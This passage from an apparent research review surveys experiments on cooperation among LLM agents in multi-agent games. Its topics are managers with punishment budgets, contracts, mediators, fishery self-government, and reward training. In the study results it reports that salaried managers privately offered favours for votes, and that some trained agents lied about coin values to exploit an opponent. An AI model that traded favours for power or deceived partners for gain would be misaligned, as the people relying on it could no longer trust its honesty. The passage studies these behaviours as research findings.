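Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put one agent in charge of a group of five. The game lasted 20 rounds and again multiplied contributions by 1.6. The manager saw what each agent contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards each round. Each token spent took 3 from the target as a punishment or gave it 3 as a reward. The spending reduced the manager's own payoff, so the manager, unlike an outside planner, had a stake in the game.

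Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. But in this comparison, only the managed groups could exchange messages. In another experiment, messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager may have added very little.

Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials per condition but report no variance, and their repeated measurements differed. Without a manager or messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another. Their measure also counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% when it contributed only half its tokens.

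A better test of the manager's effect used groups that mixed five of the six models and allowed messages, with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the groups that included Qwen Plus, which never contributed when it played with copies of itself without messages. In the group without Qwen, cooperation fell by only half a point. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager, and the group's cooperation rate was 99.5%. When an unmanaged group contained both Qwen and Grok, their contributions fell towards zero by the last round. A manager therefore seems useful mainly when several agents are inclined to free-ride.

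When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, up from two. Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups of identical models kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48.

The three studies use the same endowment, multiplier and price of punishment, so comparing their payoffs shows how group size affects the incentive to punish. Suppose an agent keeps all 20 of its tokens but would contribute them all in the next round if punished enough.

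| Study | Agents | Gained by keeping 20 tokens | Tokens spent to outweigh that gain | Value of the contribution to each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | 4 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Seyedin and colleagues | 5 | 13.6 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 7 | 15.4 | 6 | 4.6 |

A lone punisher makes a net gain in groups of up to six, but needs others to share the cost in a group of seven. Willingness to punish is therefore more notable in the seven-agent game than in the four-agent one. However, the studies used different models and prompts, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

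The manager also has only ten tokens to spend, enough to deter two free-riders, but there are four workers. If all four free-ride and the manager divides the punishment equally, each loses 7.5 and still gains by keeping its tokens. Announcing an order of punishment, as described earlier, would help, and agents that can read the announcement would not need thousands of rounds to respond to it.

### Contracts and mediators

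Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in three two-player games and a three-player public goods game. The agents could play repeatedly with the same partners, see new partners' past behaviour, delegate to a mediator or sign a contract that moves payoffs between them.

A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone, so delegating carries no risk of exploitation. The agents wrote the mediator plans and contracts themselves, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

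The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, their past behaviour visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
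| Same partners, repeated rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Giving agents more detail about new partners, including how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, reduced the score from 0.32 to 0.23. Mediators initially did worse than contracts because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate.

In the three-player public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In most settings, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents accepted the winning contracts even more often. Agents that can read a contract's terms can immediately see the benefit of accepting it, a step that is hard for gradient learners.

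Unanimous consent is still difficult to get in larger groups, and the experiments had at most three players. Tewolde and colleagues also note that rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests self-government in groups of five agents that share a fishery. The agents propose and vote on rules, which the simulation then enforces. When there were enough fish for everyone, self-government raised the survival rate of complete groups by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not support all five. Rules that stop agents from overfishing can't make up for a shortage that remains even when everyone shows restraint.

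### When the models learn from their rewards

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) updated the weights of open models from several families, training them to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted towards defection. A model's cooperation before training is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave after learning from its payoffs.

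Another game, Trust-and-Split, shows the effect of an incentive. Two players exchange messages and then divide a set of coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, but each player knows only its own half of the information that determines who values the coin more. They earn the most if they tell the truth and leave each coin to the player who values it more. Agents that learned from their own rewards told the truth but tried to take every coin, and earned an average of 27.5 per round.

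Another version of the training rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs, as a planner with unlimited funds could. These agents earned 49.9, close to the maximum. But when they played against the selfishly trained agents, they earned 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6. A planner that pays only some of the agents could therefore let the rest exploit them.

Piche and colleagues also used Advantage Alignment, the shaping method from the climate simulation described earlier. Agents trained this way earned 41.6 with each other and lost little to selfish opponents. When a new agent learned by playing against a fixed copy of one of them, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most. A new agent that played against GPT-OSS-120B, which had no such training, learned to take advantage of it, sometimes by lying about who valued the coins more. However, two of eight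 runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play, and training broke down in all three runs with a model from another family.

Agents can also apply lessons from one game to another where they don't fit. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents' payoffs were more than 27% lower with a curriculum that began with games whose equilibrium is defection than with no training. The agents applied what they had learned in those games to longer ones in which cooperation could have worked.

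Some of the results with fixed models are therefore more likely than others to hold for learners. Llama's high contributions and its willingness to pay for rewards both reduced its own short-term payoff, so training on that payoff would probably erode them unless the other agents' responses made up for the loss. Cooperation should last under a contract that makes it the better choice, because a model that reads the terms and one that learns from the payoffs would both cooperate. The simulated selection is consistent with this, since it reduced cooperation without a contract and increased it with one. But it only changed how common each model was and trained none of them, while Piche and colleagues trained models only in pairs and without an outside planner. Neither experiment tests whether a larger group would keep cooperating while its members learn.
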